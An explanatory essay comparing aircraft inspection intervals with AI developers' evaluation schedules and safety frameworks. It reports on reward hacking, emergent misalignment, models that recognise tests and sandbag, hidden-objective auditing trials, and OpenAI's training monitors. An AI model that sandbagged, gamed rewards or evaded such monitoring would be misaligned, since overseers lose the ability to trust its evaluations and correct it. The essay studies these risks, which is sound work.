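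A single remark is sometimes enough to sway a model. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models that had at first declined to choose an answer. When someone then suggested one, the models accepted right and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate, which reached 50%.

Starting a new conversation normally clears any drift that built up in the old one. A developer who cannot measure the drift can therefore limit the length of conversations, which amounts to a safe-life rule for a part that is very easy to replace.

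### How the candidates score

Reward hacking has its own row here because its growth is more predictable than that of other drift during training.

| Candidate | Measurable size | Growth law | Known critical value | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment during fine-tuning | Partly, after calibration on similar runs | No | No; researchers chose 6% | Almost no warning, but developers can discard the model before release |
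| Reward hacking during training | Yes, if a detector recognises the hack | Partly, in small models on familiar problems | No; 50% is a definition | Probably, if developers check often |
| Falling accuracy of clinical models | Yes, once outcomes are known | No; some decline steadily, some suddenly | Partly; hospitals can set one from the cost of errors | Often months, but little in a sudden shift |
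| Weaker safeguards in long conversations | Partly; depends on the judge | Partly; drift may level off | No | A few turns at best |

None of the candidates passes all four tests. Clinical models come closest in practice because hospitals can measure the errors, judge how much they matter and retrain the model on a schedule.

The best argument for the analogy is that damage tolerance also worked without perfect knowledge. Engineers used it successfully with growth predictions that could be wrong by a factor of two, because they added a margin to cover the error. By that standard, predictions of reward hacking are already good enough to help developers choose between training plans. Emergent misalignment may even be concentrated in particular parts of a model, as a crack can start at a bolt hole. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a small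 model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, by how much each contributed to the misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in all three versions. When they replaced the output of the top five heads with that of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 51% to 13% in the financial version, from 42% to 11% in the sports version and from 39% to 23% in the medical version. The result is encouraging, but the final test used only nine prompts, which is too few to establish an inspection method.

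The main argument against the analogy is that engineers can calculate a crack's critical size from the metal's toughness, but no comparable calculation links 6% misaligned answers, or hacking in half of all attempts, to a particular harm. So a developer can measure drift accurately and still not know how much is too much. A larger safety factor would not help, because there is no calculated limit to apply it to.

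A language model can also be dangerous without any drift. Its training may have left a harmful tendency that no test triggered, and a prompt that triggers it may come on the first day or never. Such a tendency is more like the weak slab at Surfside than a growing crack. Repeating the same test every month would help little, since the weights have not changed. Developers would have to test kinds of prompts they had not tried before.

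## How AI evaluation schedules compare with inspection intervals

Language models do not wear out, but developers keep replacing them with more capable ones. The leading developers therefore aim their most serious tests at dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into well-protected computers or speeding up AI research itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework that defines dangerous levels of these capabilities and describes the safeguards for models that reach them.

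Unlike a crack in a wing, growing capability can be useful. A model that finds security flaws can help the people who fix them as well as the people who exploit them. Growing capability is more like heavier traffic on a bridge, which becomes dangerous only when the load exceeds the bridge's strength. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to release a model with "High" capability once its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The danger level therefore depends on the safeguards as well as the model.

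### What prompts a test

OpenAI ties its tests mainly to releases. It tests every frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) before releasing it outside the company. It also tests agents that substantially advance capability, even if only its own staff will use them, and minor updates that prove unexpectedly capable. A new way of using an old model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, also requires testing if it makes the earlier assessment out of date. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and a group of its leaders can then ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies.

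Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also ties assessments to releases. Staff assess a new frontier model before its first external release, though low-risk trials may be exempt. For later versions, they check factors such as the model's size and its scores on general tests, and repeat the full assessment if the gain in capability could undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable.

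Anthropic relies more on the calendar. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The three-to-six-month interval applies to reports, not to particular tests, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

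Testing a model at release resembles a factory inspection more than a periodic one, which makes sense for a product whose weights then stay the same. However, people keep finding better tools and prompts for released models, so a model can become more useful to an attacker even if its weights never change. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

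### The fixed intervals of 2023

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was much closer to an aircraft inspection schedule. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is roughly the computation training would have taken without any improvements in method.

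The policy also included a safety buffer, the margin between the capability level that triggers action and the level judged dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a buffer of six times in effective compute. A model that fell just short of the trigger level at one test would have four times as much effective compute at the next, and would reach the danger level at six times. The remaining factor of 1.5 would let training continue while staff finished testing.

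This schedule guaranteed one test between the trigger and the danger level. The Air Force's half-life rule normally allows two inspections, which would have required a test at about every 2.4-fold (√6) increase. Google DeepMind adopted a similar but looser schedule in 2024. It aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Setting a safety buffer or an inspection interval requires a growth rate, a detection limit and a danger level. Anthropic had difficulty with all three. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict the buffer with its methods, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Some tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability,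 such as having it reason step by step, which is like inspecting a part without cleaning it first. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating a model's ability was low.

The same review found that Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer, but kept the fourfold trigger. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. That is a fair reason, since a hurried inspection may find nothing. But a better inspection justifies a longer interval only if it detects the problem earlier or the problem is growing slowly enough, and Anthropic's explanation included no estimate of either.

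The danger level was also hard to define. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) reports that a long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic then replaced the old scheme with the Risk Reports.

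Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they only offset a slowdown from other causes. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google still uses a safety buffer by setting "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. It may also test more often if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. But its description of this process doesn't include the buffer's size or a way to calculate it. If a model reaches an alert threshold and Google judges it to be still far from the critical level, Google may change the threshold. That can be reasonable, but the people who approved a later first inspection for the MD-11's lugs also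 thought their decision was reasonable.

The problem extends beyond Google. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A developer can't calculate a safety buffer until it has defined the limit it must stay below. The scores apply to written commitments, not to what companies do, and Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks.

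### A hypothetical testing schedule

As an invented example, suppose the score of a developer's best model on some open-ended measure of capability doubles every four months, and the danger level is four times today's score. The developer's models would reach that level in eight months. If testing and responding take two months, the last useful test must start by month six, when the score is about 2.8 times today's.

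Applying the half-life rule to the full eight months would give a test every four months. The second test would then start on the day the models became dangerous. The developer has to subtract the two months first and halve the remaining six, which gives a test every three months. The results change considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Months until danger | Latest useful start (month) | Longest interval that allows two tests (months) |
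|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Score doubles every three months | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Score doubles every two months | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Danger level is three times today's score | 6.3 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Testing and response take four months | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Response time matters much more for AI evaluation schedules than for aircraft inspection intervals. A mechanic who finds a crack can ground the aircraft that day, and the crack stops growing. An AI developer may have to build new safeguards, possibly while training its next model.

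The calculation also assumes that scores grow smoothly, but they rise in steps as new models arrive. If the developer in this example introduced one model every four months, each scoring twice as high as the last, the second new model would be at the danger level on its first day. Testing on a fixed schedule would then be of little use, and the developer would need to test each model during training, before anyone relied on it.

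### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI faced such a step in August 2026. Under its framework, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that level after a few days of tests on an unreleased model, Astra. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it. The testing alone took more than three weeks.

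OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. The company slowed down partly because of the test results and partly in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

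The episode is decent evidence that tests can catch a dangerous capability before release and that a developer will act on the results. It also shows how little warning a developer may get. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but eleven days after the first alarm it was still planning a revision.

OpenAI has since added continuous monitoring, much as engineers fitted acoustic sensors to the surviving decks of the Carola Bridge. Automatic detectors check the internal activity of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much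 computing power as the activity it covers. Because it looks for harmful actions, it can't replace tests of what a model is capable of.

In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI acknowledges that matching aviation's rigour will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

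### The search for one measure

A shared schedule would be easier to write if every developer measured progress the same way. On 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

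Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability, p, to the word that actually comes next:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

If p is always one in eight, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The average in the exponent is called the cross-entropy loss, and in 2023 Anthropic gave it as an example of how to track effective compute. The new proposal therefore brings back part of the older scheme.

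Like crack length, perplexity is a continuous number that is fairly easy to measure, and developers could use it to compare their models if they agreed on the text and on how to count words. On 4 December, however, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but warned that such limits would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

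Kaplan's objection is serious because reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, not for predicting text. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into computers while its perplexity hardly changed. The training that OpenAI paused in August was reinforcement learning. Perplexity also has no known critical value, so developers would have to choose any limit by judgement.

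### When the model recognises the test

A language model may be able to tell that it is being tested and could then behave differently, whereas a crack does not change when an inspector arrives. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues mixed evaluation transcripts with ones from real use and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for random guessing. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 0.83 figure is probably out of date.

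A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. OpenAI calls it sandbagging when the model does behave differently, so that its test performance differs significantly from its performance in real conditions. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans either to use a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. The second option resembles the Air Force's assumption that a clean inspection has missed a crack just below the detectable size, but developers have no comparable trials from which to estimate the bound.

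Sandbagging would also undermine repeated testing. If a model recognises two tests for the same reason and deliberately underperforms on both, the second adds almost nothing, much like inspecting a closed box from the outside twice for a crack on the inside. Anthropic's policy does not guarantee safety from misaligned models, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

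AI researchers have begun to run a version of aviation's detection trials, using models with planted flaws. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Later that year, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Jordan Taylor and colleagues prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a team of testers could not reliably identify which ones did.

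Both trials are much too small to give a detection rate in the sense used in aviation. *AuditBench*, released in 2026, contains 56 models with hidden behaviours, close to the 60 flaws that the US military expects in a crack-detection trial. However, the models share only 14 kinds of behaviour, so they provide less independent evidence than 56 different flaws would.

Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The same doubt applied to the rivet-hole cracks that researchers at Purdue cut with a wire. A trial of hidden objectives also does not measure how often a developer's biology or cyber tests would miss a dangerous capability. To measure that rate, testers would need models whose true ability someone had established by other means.

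### Who can enforce the schedule

Airlines must by law follow their inspection schedules, whereas Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company issued five versions between February and July 2026. It publishes each change with an explanation, so outsiders can at least see when a commitment has weakened.

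The law is starting to impose some obligations. Stelling and colleagues explain that California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both sets of rules. The company's Preparedness Framework remains separate and, according to OpenAI (2026), includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Developers still largely decide for themselves when to test and what result would be dangerous, whereas aircraft manufacturers have to satisfy a regulator on both.

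Outside review is limited as well. Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and have 30 days to comment, but they may finish after the company has made its decision. About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outsider to check whether it followed its own procedures. This check can confirm that the company did so, but not that its tests would find a dangerous model. Similarly, Pennsylvania's bridge programme had met most of its federal measures when the Fern Hollow Bridge fell.

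The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits Google's latest revision with several improvements but concludes that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies in autumn 2026. In October Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators working inside a company can see test results before a release and notice skipped tests, which readers of a published report cannot do.

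Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. That deadline comes from a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

The embedded assessors' main power is to publish what they find. The FAA, by contrast, could ground every MD-11 within days of the Louisville crash, whatever UPS or Boeing thought. OpenAI itself chose to pause its training in August, and the decision about when to resume was also its own.
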